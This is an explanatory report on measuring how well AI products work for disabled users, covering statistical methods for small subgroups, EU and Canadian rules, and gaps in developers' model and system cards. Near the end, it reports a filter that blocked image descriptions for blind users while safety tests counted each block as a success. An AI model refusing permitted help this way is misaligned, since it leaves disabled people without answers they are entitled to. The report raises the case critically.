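Suppose a person with an intellectual disability gets twice as long as others to answer questions about a chatbot's reply, and an assistant reads the questions aloud. These accommodations help the evaluator measure whether the person understood the reply, because without them the score would also depend on how fast the person reads the questions. However, the test conditions are then no longer the same for everyone. A higher score could come from the extra time or the assistant, and the person may not have either when using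 the chatbot at home.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the evaluator decides what the test should measure and how people will use the product. Reading the questions aloud is fair because the questions aren't part of the product. Reading the chatbot's reply aloud is fair if the product can do so too, but not if the test measures whether the person can read it. Extra time makes sense for a leaflet that people read at home, but it would hide a problem with a ticket machine that resets after 30 seconds.

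The Austrian study limited sessions for people with intellectual disabilities to five participants so that staff could help them more easily, while control group sessions had up to 12. This difference in support has little effect on the comparison between versions of the text, because every reader saw all three versions under the same conditions. But it does affect the comparison between the groups, and the 45-point gap might have been larger with equal support.

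When it is unclear which conditions are right, an evaluator can test both. For time limits, one session may be enough if the evaluator notes how far the person has got when the normal limit runs out, then lets them finish. For help from another person, the evaluator needs four conditions. The figures in this invented example are the share of steps people complete when renewing a bus pass.

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
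|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30% | 55% |
| With a helper | 70% | 75% |

The chatbot adds 25 percentage points for people on their own but only 5 for people with a helper, so an evaluator who tested it only with helpers present would conclude that it makes little difference. Testing only people on their own might lead the evaluator to recommend the chatbot as a replacement for the helper, although people do better with just a helper (70%) than with just the chatbot (55%).

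A Stanford study of reading support for students with intellectual and developmental disabilities used a similar design, comparing results at baseline, with no support, with adult support and with AI support. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Enhance Reading Comprehension & Learning Outcomes* (2025), a seminar announcement, says students gave better answers with AI support but includes no figures. The comparison with adult support will matter most to a school deciding how to spend its money.

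### Comparing people with themselves

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by measuring each person with and without the AI system:

person's gain = score with the system − score without it

The average difference between each person's results with and without the system shows whether it helps. People may differ enormously in memory or reading, but each person's ability is largely the same in both conditions. Each person can also have the accommodations they need, as long as these don't change either. Redmon compared adapted and original passages this way.

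People may improve simply because they have done the task before. Xue's study of the Microsoft Teams guide used a multiple-probe design, which guards against this. The researcher measures everyone a few times without the tool, then introduces it to one person at a time. These figures are invented, and an asterisk marks the sessions with the guide:

| Share of steps completed | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Session 6 |
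|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 30% | 35% | 70%* | 75%* | 80%* | 80%* |
| Student B | 40% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 75%* | 80%* |

Student A improved in session 3, when the guide became available, while Student B did not improve until session 5. If practice or a change in teaching had caused the improvement, both scores would probably have risen at about the same time. The early sessions also show how much each student's score usually varies, so one good day is less likely to be mistaken for an effect.

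The design works less well for people with dementia, because their baseline may fall during the study. A tool that keeps someone's score steady for a year could be very valuable, yet the measured gain would be zero. Alternating days with and without the tool handles this better than switching once, if what people learn on one day doesn't carry over to the next.

A gain also doesn't show that a product is good enough. Someone who goes from following 20% of medicine instructions correctly to 40% still gets most of them wrong. And a gain doesn't show how well the product works for people with cognitive impairments compared with other users. To measure that gap, an evaluator still has to give both groups the same task and report each group's scores, not just its gains.

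## Small samples and the uncertainty of subgroup scores

Scores for disabled users are often based on a few dozen people or photographs. In the product test by Garg and colleagues, 55 photographs were rotated but had no other flaw, and GPT-4.1 described 49 of them correctly, or 89.1%. A different set of 55 such photographs would probably have given a somewhat different score. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether the difference would be one point or ten.

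### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, over many samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. The usual textbook formula for a score p from n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula works for large samples but can give absurd results for small ones. Garg and colleagues had nine clean photographs of products with both a rounded label and a large panel of text, such as the back of a can. GPT-4.1 got all nine right, so p = 1 and the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, even though nine photographs can't prove that the model never fails.

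The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 49 correct out of 55, p is 0.891 and z²/n is 0.070. The middle of the range is (0.891 + 0.035)/1.070 = 0.865, and the formula adds and subtracts 0.084, which gives 78.2% to 94.9%. The middle is below the score of 89.1% because, when a score is near 100%, the model's true accuracy can be further below the score than above it.

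| Photographs | Correct | Score | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 718 of 729 | 98.5% | 97.6% to 99.4% | 97.3% to 99.2% |
| Rotated only | 49 of 55 | 89.1% | 80.9% to 97.3% | 78.2% to 94.9% |
| One rarer flaw, such as bad lighting | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | 76.0% to 107.3% | 64.6% to 98.5% |
| Clean, rounded label and text panel | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 70.1% to 100% |

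The 12 photographs with a rarer flaw have a higher score than the rotated ones, but their interval is too wide to conclude that they are easier.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods for small tests with right-or-wrong answers and found that the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval performed best. The textbook approach also falls short for other measures. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares clinical prediction models, ran simulations in which intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 91.4% of the time in groups of ten.

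Some of the uncertainty comes from the model, which may describe the same photograph differently on a second try. Running it several times on each photograph and averaging the results reduces this part without requiring more participants, who may be hard to find. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which four runs per question halve the variance of the score. More runs could reduce the variance in that example by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

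None of these intervals accounts for a biased sample. If the people who took the photographs were unusually skilled, or the evaluator left out the hardest pictures, even a narrow interval can miss the true score.

### The interval for a gap

Evaluators usually want to know about the gap between two groups, which is less certain than either group's score. In the AFB survey, 61 of 290 BLV users of image descriptions reported a harmful mistake, compared with 15 of 164 nondisabled users. Hanuschock and Silverman give no interval for the difference. For two separate groups, a 95% interval is

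(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here the difference is 21.0 − 9.1 = 11.9 points, with a margin of 6.4 points, so the interval runs from about 5 to 18 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

Two groups may still differ when the interval for the difference between them includes zero. Among sighted disabled users, 14 of 168 reported harm, almost the same share as among nondisabled users. But the interval for that difference runs from 7 points lower to 5 points higher, so a moderate gap in either direction is still possible.

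The formula changes when two systems face the same cases. On the flawed product photographs, GPT-4.1 was right on 846 of 1,130 and Gemini on 810, a lead of 3.2 points. If each model had received different photographs, the interval would run from −0.5 to 6.8 points, and the lead could be luck. But a photograph that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question, which gives a standard error of

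√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two scores' standard errors and r is the correlation between the models' results. If r were 0.5, the interval would be 0.6 to 5.8 points, which excludes zero. An evaluator gets this extra precision without recruiting anyone, though only for comparing systems or conditions. Blind and sighted users are different people, so their results can't be paired in this way.

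### How many people a test needs

Before recruiting, an evaluator can estimate how many people it takes to detect a gap of a given size. The usual target is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the gap is real. The number needed in each group is about

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table assumes that the app is right for 90% of sighted users and that each person contributes one result.

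| True score for blind users | Gap | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 points | 29 |
| 70% | 20 points | 59 |
| 80% | 10 points | 197 |
| 85% | 5 points | 683 |

If the gap between two groups' scores is half as large, detecting it takes more than three times as many people. Gaps are also harder to detect when scores are near 50%, where results vary most. Detecting the difference between 55% and 45% takes 389 people in each group.

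Sighted testers are easier to find, but adding more of them helps only up to a point. Even if the evaluator knew the sighted users' score exactly, detecting the 10-point gap would still take about 126 blind people. Few studies of disabled users are that large. Even in the clinical study mentioned above, which had much more data, only 57 of the 156 subgroups for which a minimum size could be calculated had enough people.

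A study with 30 people in each group can be worth running, since it would probably detect a 30-point gap if there were one. But if it finds no gap, that doesn't show that the app works equally well for everyone.

### Many trials from a few people

Researchers often make up for having few participants by collecting many results from each one. The eight blind people in the computer-use agent study issued 1,258 commands, and GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them. Kodandaram and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 49.8% to 55.3%, calculated by treating each command as an independent result.

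The 1,258 commands weren't independent of one another. The participants ranged from beginners to experts, and each contributed between 136 and 179 commands. Someone who phrases requests clearly, or mostly asks for simple formatting, will have a high success rate throughout. Many commands were also variations on the same request, since they covered only 304 different tasks.

The design effect shows how much this matters. If each person contributes m results, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person, then

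design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = number of results / design effect

Here m is 1,258/8, or about 157. The study doesn't report ρ. If it is 0.05, meaning that commands from the same person are only slightly more alike than commands from different people, the design effect is 1 + 156.25 × 0.05, or about 8.8, and the effective sample is 1,258/8.8, or about 143.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample |
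|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,258 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 491 |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 143 |
| 0.20 | 32 | 39 |
| 1 | 157 | 8 |

With an effective sample of 143, the interval widens to about 44% to 61%. That is still too narrow, because eight people give only a rough idea of how much people differ. Replacing 1.96 in the textbook formula with 2.36, the value for eight independent units, gives about 43% to 62%.

A longer study would barely help, because twice as many commands from the same eight people would raise the effective sample only from 143 to 151, and no number of commands could raise it above 8/0.05 = 160. Adding eight more people with the same number of commands each would double the effective sample. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) likewise says that taking many measurements from a few people doesn't replace recruiting independent participants when the aim is to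 learn about a population.

Even a correlation of 0.05 can matter, and effects of this size occur in ordinary AI tests. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error, a design effect of about nine. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters (here, passages) beside the number of questions. For tests with disabled users, the number of clusters is usually the number of people.

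The intervals in the CLIP study are even narrower. Massiceti and colleagues report that CLIP recognised 41.8% of assistive objects filmed on their own, plus or minus 0.1 points. They calculated that margin by counting each test of 27,500 images on 25 variants of CLIP as a separate result. But the images are frames from videos of 55 objects, drawn from a collection filmed by 67 people, and two frames of the same guide cane may be almost identical. If results for frames of the same object had a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), the 27,500 frames would provide about as much information as 180 independent images, and the margin would be about 7 points.

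The published margin is reasonable for estimating how well these CLIP variants do on these particular videos, but estimating how well they would do on other blind people's canes and note-takers requires a wider one. The 17-point gap between assistive and ordinary objects would probably still be clear with the wider margin, but a gap of three or four points might not be.

The rotated product photographs have less of this problem, because they come from VizWiz, which has pictures from more than 11,000 people.

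### Borrowing information from similar groups

When a group is too small to give a reliable score and the evaluator can't recruit more people, partial pooling can help. It combines the group's own score with the average of similar groups:

estimate = k × group's own score + (1 − k) × average score

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² measures how much the groups' true scores vary, σ² how much individual results vary, and n is the number of people in the group. A large group has a k close to 1, so its estimate stays near its own score, while a small group's estimate moves towards the average.

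Suppose an evaluator tests a label-reading app on many groups, with one label per person. The groups' average score is 80%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so τ² is 0.01. For a score of 80%, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Three of the groups might look like this:

| Group | People | Own score | k | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader users | 400 | 82% | 0.96 | 82% |
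| Magnifier users | 100 | 76% | 0.86 | 77% |
| People with low vision and dementia | 10 | 50% | 0.38 | 68% |

Five right answers out of ten could easily be bad luck, so the estimate for the smallest group moves more than halfway to the average.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use a more flexible version. They predict each group's score from an overall level plus an adjustment for each characteristic, such as age or gender. They also give every combination its own adjustment, so that a group can differ from what its separate characteristics suggest. The method then chooses the adjustments that make this total as small as possible:

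sum over groups of (predicted score − own score)² / variance + λ × total size of the adjustments

If λ is zero, every group keeps its own score. If λ is very large, all the groups get the same score. The researchers choose a value in between by testing which best predicts data they held back.

They tested the method on hospital records of people with diabetes, using a model that predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days. The full set had 73,988 admissions, which gave them nearly exact scores for 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. They then drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate those scores from the samples. Almost half the groups in a sample had fewer than 25 patients, and one, Hispanic women aged 80 or over, had six.

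Structured regression estimated the true scores much more accurately than scoring each group separately did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older, simpler pooling methods were about as accurate. The intervals from structured regression contained the true value about as often as they should, but were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones. Pooling therefore improves the estimate for a small group more than it narrows the interval around it.

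A second test used 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers to compare the errors of five speech recognition systems. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, race and gender seemed to have a combined effect beyond their separate ones. When they averaged each speaker's results first, to account for similarities between recordings of the same person, the intervals were much wider and the evidence for a combined effect disappeared.

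Neither test involved disability, and later methods may do better. *SureMap* (2024) was more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes records. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines a limited number of checked answers with automatic predictions and shares information between related categories. It also adds a way to check how accurate the resulting estimates are.

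Pooling can hide the group that most needs attention. If people with low vision and dementia truly get the right answer only half the time, partial pooling would shrink the estimate of their shortfall from 30 points to 12 because other people do well.

Herlihy and colleagues' partial answer is that each group has its own adjustment, so its estimate approaches its true score as the data grow. In the example, a score of 50% from 100 people would give an estimate of 54%. Partial pooling is also much safer than full pooling, which gives every group the same score. *SureMap* found that full pooling did best only when data were extremely scarce, and that it did badly on small groups.

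Evaluators may never get more data on a group of ten people, and a pooled estimate, though more accurate on average, can still be wrong about an unusual group. Evaluators often have good reason to expect a particular combination of impairments to be unusual, so they should publish the group's own score and size beside the pooled estimate. The pooled estimate is useful for deciding where to recruit next, but a developer shouldn't use it to reassure a group whose own results were poor.

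### Difference, ratio and worst group

Even with exact scores, an evaluator has to choose how to state the gap. Here are three invented apps:

| | App A | App B | App C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for sighted users | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| Right for blind users | 92% | 86% | 64% |
| Difference | 7 points | **4 points** | 6 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 8.0 | 1.4 | **1.2** |
| Worst-group score | **92%** | 86% | 64% |

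Each measure ranks a different app best (in bold). App C has the lowest ratio mainly because it makes so many mistakes for everyone. App B would come out best if the ratio used correct answers instead. A blind person choosing between the three should take App A, even though it has the largest difference and ratio.

The worst-group score is therefore the best of the three for choosing a product. The difference between the groups' scores better shows how many more failures blind users experience, but a developer could reduce it by making the app worse for sighted people. Publishing both groups' scores lets readers calculate any of these measures.

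Ratios are also unstable when one of the rates is low. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* reports that 7.4% of disabled job seekers who took an automated test or interview had to change something on their computer for it, compared with 1.7% of nondisabled ones. The first rate is more than four times the second, but the percentages represent only ten people and one person. If one more nondisabled person had needed to make a change, the ratio would have halved. The ratio for harm from image descriptions, 2.3, is based on larger counts, but its 95% interval still runs from about 1.4 to 3.9.

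The worst-group score has a different weakness. When there are many small groups, one may score lowest just by chance. Suppose an app is right 80% of the time for each of 20 groups, and an evaluator tests it with ten people from each. There is about a 49% chance that at least one group will score 50% or less.

### Many comparisons

The same problem affects significance tests. If an app works equally well for everyone and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

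The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used this correction when comparing each subgroup of patients with everyone outside it. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. Finding the 10-point gap in the earlier table would take about 374 people in each group instead of 197, which is difficult when participants are scarce.

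It is better to test fewer comparisons. Barocas and colleagues think evaluations that test stated hypotheses are most practical for a few important groups. An evaluator could name two or three comparisons in advance, such as screen-reader users against sighted users, and treat any other gap as a hypothesis to test with new participants.

The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) result for self-driving cars is statistically borderline. About 17 of 35 blind or low-vision riders called the ride fully accessible, compared with about 97 of 130 sighted riders. A rough calculation gives a p-value between 0.003 and 0.006, depending on the test. If AFB had compared riders in all 11 of its disability categories, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0045, and whether the result passed would depend on the test. But AFB had an obvious reason to look at blind riders, and those riders' complaints about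 finding the car make the gap more believable than the p-value alone would.

### When to report individual cases

Some groups are too small for any of these methods. Silverman and colleagues' survey had nine respondents with an intellectual disability, so each person accounted for 11 percentage points of the group's result. If none of the nine had reported a harmful mistake, the Wilson interval would still run from 0% to 30%. A random sample of 200 people from the same survey would contain about one such person on average, and none about a third of the time.

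When a subgroup is small, an account of what happened to each person is more useful than a percentage. One blind or low-vision job seeker in the AFB survey took a test that required decisions based on pictures and had ChatGPT describe them, but the descriptions kept changing. A developer can address this by providing fixed descriptions, without knowing what percentage of blind applicants have the problem.

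Individual cases are also valuable when an error is severe. A participant in the survey by Garg and colleagues said an AI tool had given medicine names completely different from those on the packet. Another report described prescriptions that seemed to be taking far too long to finish, until the person called the pharmacy. If a tool misreads the name on a legible packet even once, its developer should investigate without waiting to measure how often this happens.

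Such reports can't show whether one app is safer than another, because a popular app will attract more complaints, but evaluators can use them to decide what to measure next. After the prescription case, for instance, they might measure how often the app names the wrong medicine in a few hundred photographs of packets taken by different blind people.

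## What standards and laws require

Most accessibility laws deal with interfaces and don't specify how accurate an AI system must be for disabled people. A Canadian standard and the European Union's AI Act do call for performance results for particular groups, but neither sets a minimum score.

### Canada's standard

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) is for organisations that build, buy or use AI. Four of its clauses directly concern measurement.

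| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2.3 | Before using AI as an accommodation, evaluate possible inequities together with the person it is for | How to evaluate, and which results rule the tool out |
| 11.1.2 | Validate and tune systems to be comparably accurate, reliable and robust for people with disabilities and for others | How close is "comparable" |
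| 11.1.3 | Assess and report performance using disaggregated results for people with disabilities | Which groups and measures, how many people, and who receives the report |
| 11.1.4 | Continuously monitor performance and the real-world impact of AI-assisted decisions | How often to measure, and how to find harms that nobody reports |

The standard is voluntary, so "must" in this table applies only to an organisation that wants to claim compliance. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, can't enforce the standard. It writes its standards for federally regulated organisations, such as banks and airlines, and can recommend them to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act. *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Baker Botts, suggests that buyers may write the requirements into contracts, in which case developers should expect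 requests for disaggregated results.

Clause 10.2.3 concerns individuals rather than groups. Suppose an employer wants to replace a blind employee's human reader with a description app. The app may read 90% of blind people's documents correctly and still fail on the handwritten forms that this employee handles all day. The employer would learn more from testing the app on 20 of those forms than from the average. The standard calls the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average "statistical discrimination", and it warns that proportional representation in the data doesn't eliminate this harm. A person with an unusual combination of impairments can get poor results even from a model that did well in a test with results carefully broken down by group.

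The word "comparably" in clause 11.1.2 greatly affects how many people a test needs. To show that performance is comparable, an organisation has to choose the largest shortfall it would accept, then collect enough results for the confidence interval to exclude anything worse. Failing to find a gap isn't enough. Suppose an app's true accuracy is 90% for both blind and sighted users, and each person contributes one result. To have an 80% chance of showing that blind users' score is less than 10 points lower, the organisation needs about 141 people in each group. If it will accept only 5 points, it needs about 565, though it could say it had followed the clause with either limit.

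Clause 11.1.3 is a single sentence, and one figure for all disabled people would arguably satisfy it. In the AFB survey, a combined figure of this kind for self-driving cars hid the much lower figure for blind and low-vision riders. The standard is also inconsistent about whether disaggregated metrics are required. Clause 11.2.3 only recommends them in accuracy assessments, while clause 12.2.3 makes them compulsory for organisations that use a risk assessment framework.

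For monitoring, clause 11.1.4 refers to clause 12.8, which requires a public registry of harms, contested decisions, barriers and unequal treatment. Such a registry would include a refused benefit that someone appealed, but it would miss most errors that users don't notice and so can't report. The organisation must also agree on thresholds for unacceptable risk with national disability organisations, and clause 12.13.3 requires it to stop using a system that no longer meets its accessibility or equity criteria.

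The standard calls for thresholds but leaves each organisation to set them. The committee accepts in the introduction that precise, testable specifications best support compliance. It avoided them because disabled people's needs and uses of AI vary and keep changing, and because a precise rule would soon fall behind the technology. More precise technical guidance is supposed to follow.

Standards and laws have good reason not to set a fixed threshold such as 95%, which might be too strict for describing holiday photographs and too lax for reading medicine doses. They have less reason to leave out what a report must contain. A requirement to state how many blind people took part in testing, for example, would suit any product and wouldn't go out of date with the next model.

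### High-risk systems in the EU

Most of the AI Act's testing and documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An ordinary app that describes photographs would usually be neither, so the high-risk duties would not apply to most of the products in the studies above. An automated test that an employer uses to sort job applicants would be high-risk.

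The company that supplies such a system, which the Act calls the provider, must give instructions to the organisation that uses it, the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the current text, these must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups "on which the system is intended to be used". The provider must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include:

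- the degrees of accuracy for those specific people or groups, as well as the overall accuracy expected
- the metrics used for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory impacts
- the reasons why the performance metrics are appropriate
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

Annex IV requires more detail than the Canadian standard does, but the documentation is mainly for regulators. Neither provision gives a blind applicant the right to see the figures. Neither mentions disability, so a provider could argue that a breakdown by age and sex is enough. The wording about people "on which" a hiring system is used clearly covers applicants, but it might not cover a blind recruiter who operates the system.

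No provider has to meet these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need to comply were late. As of December 2026, the new dates have not changed.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
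| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore start selling a hiring test in November 2027 and never have to document its accuracy for disabled applicants, provided it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

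The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Article 13, for certain products in Annex I where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission can't use this power to limit Article 16, which contains the Act's accessibility requirement.

### Accessibility laws

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* gives that requirement in one line: a high-risk system must comply with the accessibility requirements of two EU directives. One covers the websites and apps of public bodies. The other is the European Accessibility Act, officially the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), which has applied since June 2025 to a list of consumer products and services. It covers smartphones, ticket machines, online shops and consumer banking, among others. A bank's chatbot would have to work with a screen reader, for instance, because it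 is part of a banking service.

Lawyers may disagree about how much Article 16 adds. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, takes the accessibility requirements to apply only where a high-risk system already falls within the scope of the directives. On that reading, a private employer's hiring test could be exempt because it isn't a consumer service. But Article 16 contains no such exception, and the Act's recitals, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describe full compliance by providers as essential. The difference could determine whether disabled job applicants can take the test.

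In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make the technology they buy, develop and use accessible. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments and many private businesses. A 2024 Justice Department rule under the ADA sets the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, level AA, as the standard for state and local governments' websites and apps. The Section 508 standards use the older WCAG 2.0. The European standard for digital products, EN 301 549, also draws on WCAG.

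Passing these standards is no evidence that a model is accurate. Suppose the developer of a description app replaces GPT-4.1 with Molmo, which got only about half as many flawed photographs right in the product test by Garg and colleagues. An auditor who checked the app's interface against WCAG would reach the same verdict before and after the switch, because every button would still have its label.

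WCAG deals with the content of descriptions only when a website uses them as text alternatives for its images, which must serve the same purpose as the images. A shop that publishes a wrong AI-written description of a product can therefore fail the standard. But the auditor is assessing the shop's page, so the result doesn't show how often the model that wrote the description is wrong, or for which users.

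US law comes closer to requiring accuracy in its rules on human help. The ADA requires governments and many businesses to communicate effectively with disabled people, sometimes by providing a reader. Its regulations say that a qualified reader must be able to read accurately. A clinic that gave a blind patient an app instead of a reader would have trouble showing that the app met a similar standard unless it had results from tests with blind people.

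### Measuring disability and protecting data about it

An evaluator can't report results for blind people without knowing which participants are blind. But the GDPR, the European data protection law, treats health information, including disability, as a special category that organisations may not process unless an exception applies. This restriction makes sense because an insurer or employer that learned of someone's dementia from a leaked test file could use it against them.

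The Canadian standard calls for disaggregated results, but this conflicts with its requirement that data be anonymised so well that nobody can identify the people in it again. Accessibility Standards Canada notes that disability data is highly distinctive and so easy to trace to a person. For example, the AFB survey included nine people with an intellectual disability. If a file gave each person's age in five bands and region in four, there would be 20 possible combinations. If each combination were equally likely, about six of the nine would be the only person with theirs, and a neighbour who knew they had taken part could pick out their answers. Publishing only group totals and withholding very small counts makes this less likely, but the evaluator still holds the full file.

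Explicit consent is the simplest way for an evaluator to hold such data lawfully in Europe. Participants agree to a stated use of their photographs, answers and disability information, and can also agree to let other researchers reuse them. Relying on consent can narrow the sample, and some participants can't legally give it. Others, such as job applicants who fear rejection, may not feel free to refuse. The Canadian standard, like the GDPR, lets people withdraw consent at any time, but researchers can't easily retrieve every copy of data they have already shared.

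The AI Act provides a second route, which lets organisations check for bias without relying on consent. Article 10(5) originally limited this route to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which companies can already use even though their other duties start later. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, such as those likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities asked for the "strictly necessary" limit in January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes it.

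ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* sets out six conditions, and several of them would affect how an evaluator works.

| Condition | Effect on a test with disabled people |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | The evaluator must explain why, for example, artificially blurred photographs are not enough |
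| Technical limits on reuse, and strong security, including pseudonymisation | Names have to be kept apart from results |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff can see who has which disability |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | An outside researcher can't check the individual results |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | The evaluator may be unable to rerun the test on the next model |
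| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | The evaluator has to decide what to test before opening the data |

These conditions make Article 4a a poor basis for a public collection like VizWiz, whose value comes from sharing and reuse. It suits an organisation that already holds the information. A bank that sends some customers Braille statements, for example, could check whether its credit-scoring system rejects them more often than similar customers. But Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to test for bias in systems that aren't high-risk, so the developer of a description app may use sensitive data to compare blind and sighted users' results but doesn't have to.

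A developer can also let another organisation hold the sensitive data. For example, an organisation of blind people could test the app with consenting members and send the developer only the scores for each group. The developer would learn how large the gap between groups is, but not who took part. It also would not see the individual errors it needs to fix the app, unless some members agreed to share theirs.

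Evaluators can collect less personal information by asking whether someone uses a screen reader, which they need to know to test an interface, and leaving out the person's diagnosis, which they don't need. The answer still deserves protection because it often reveals that the person is blind, but a leak would expose less than if the diagnosis were included.

In the United States, the ADA generally forbids employers to ask applicants about a disability before making a job offer, so an employer that wants to check how well an AI hiring test works for disabled applicants can't simply add the question to its application form. The company that sells the test can instead pay disabled people to take it. They aren't applying for a job, so they can say what they need without risking one.

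## What a subgroup report should contain

Developers can already publish results for disabled people in a model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a released model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, designed the card partly to show how well a model works for different groups. They asked developers to report results with confidence intervals for each group and for combinations of groups. A card should also name relevant groups that are missing from the test data.

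"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card, for a model that detects smiles, that leaves out disability. The model's intended uses include describing pictures to blind people, but the card gives results only by age and gender. It also lists race, skin type, camera and lighting as factors that might affect the results, but not whether a blind person took the photograph.

### What current system cards report

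Large developers now also publish system cards, which are much longer and mostly about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for users under 18 in six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders, so OpenAI can clearly test a subgroup when it thinks the group faces particular risks. The card's sections on model safety, health and hallucinations report no separate results for disabled users.

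Two of the tests in those sections have limited relevance to blind people. One combines images with forbidden requests and measures whether the model responds safely, not whether it can read a medicine label. The other uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, so it probably includes few of the errors that blind users don't notice.

Anthropic reports in its summary for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model performed much like earlier ones on prompts about user wellbeing or "bias and integrity". Its summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers cyber capabilities and the risk of catastrophic harm. Google describes a broader purpose for its model cards, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) promises essential information, including known limitations. Poor accuracy on blind people's photographs would be such a limitation, but none of these summaries gives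 the models' accuracy on those photographs.

### Why developers rarely have the figures

In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at one large technology company, where the researchers also worked. A safety analyst there said the team tested for gender, race and religion, but "we never focused on disability".

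The company's accessibility guidelines were written mainly for ordinary screens and buttons. It had separate guidelines for responsible AI, which reviewers applied mostly to race and gender. Both reviews could easily miss a model that often misread blind people's photographs. Nobody was sure who should pay to fix such problems. One manager said a software team and a hardware team passed an accessibility fault between them "like a hot potato".

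Finding participants was also difficult. One team aimed for 10% of its participants to have a disability of any kind, which meant two people in a study of 20. Another wanted to study colleagues who used assistive technology, but had moved on by the time it got approval.

Before any analysis, a data scientist left out unintelligible speech recordings, although a colleague said they had probably come from people with speech disabilities. Any accuracy score based on the remaining recordings would have been too high.

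Safety rules can also work against disabled users. One product let blind people ask about images, but a filter blocked descriptions of sexual content, even when sighted users could see the image. A safety test would count each blocked description as a success, even though the blind user would get no answer.

These interviews show how a company can fail to produce results for disabled people without anyone deciding against it. One manager added accessibility to her product's requirements, then reminded colleagues about it for six months until the company considered funding the work. A standard list of what to report would make such work less dependent on one person's persistence. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because they come from a single company, usually with one person per team, and at least one participant volunteered in order to say that the company needed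 to do better.

### What to include

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
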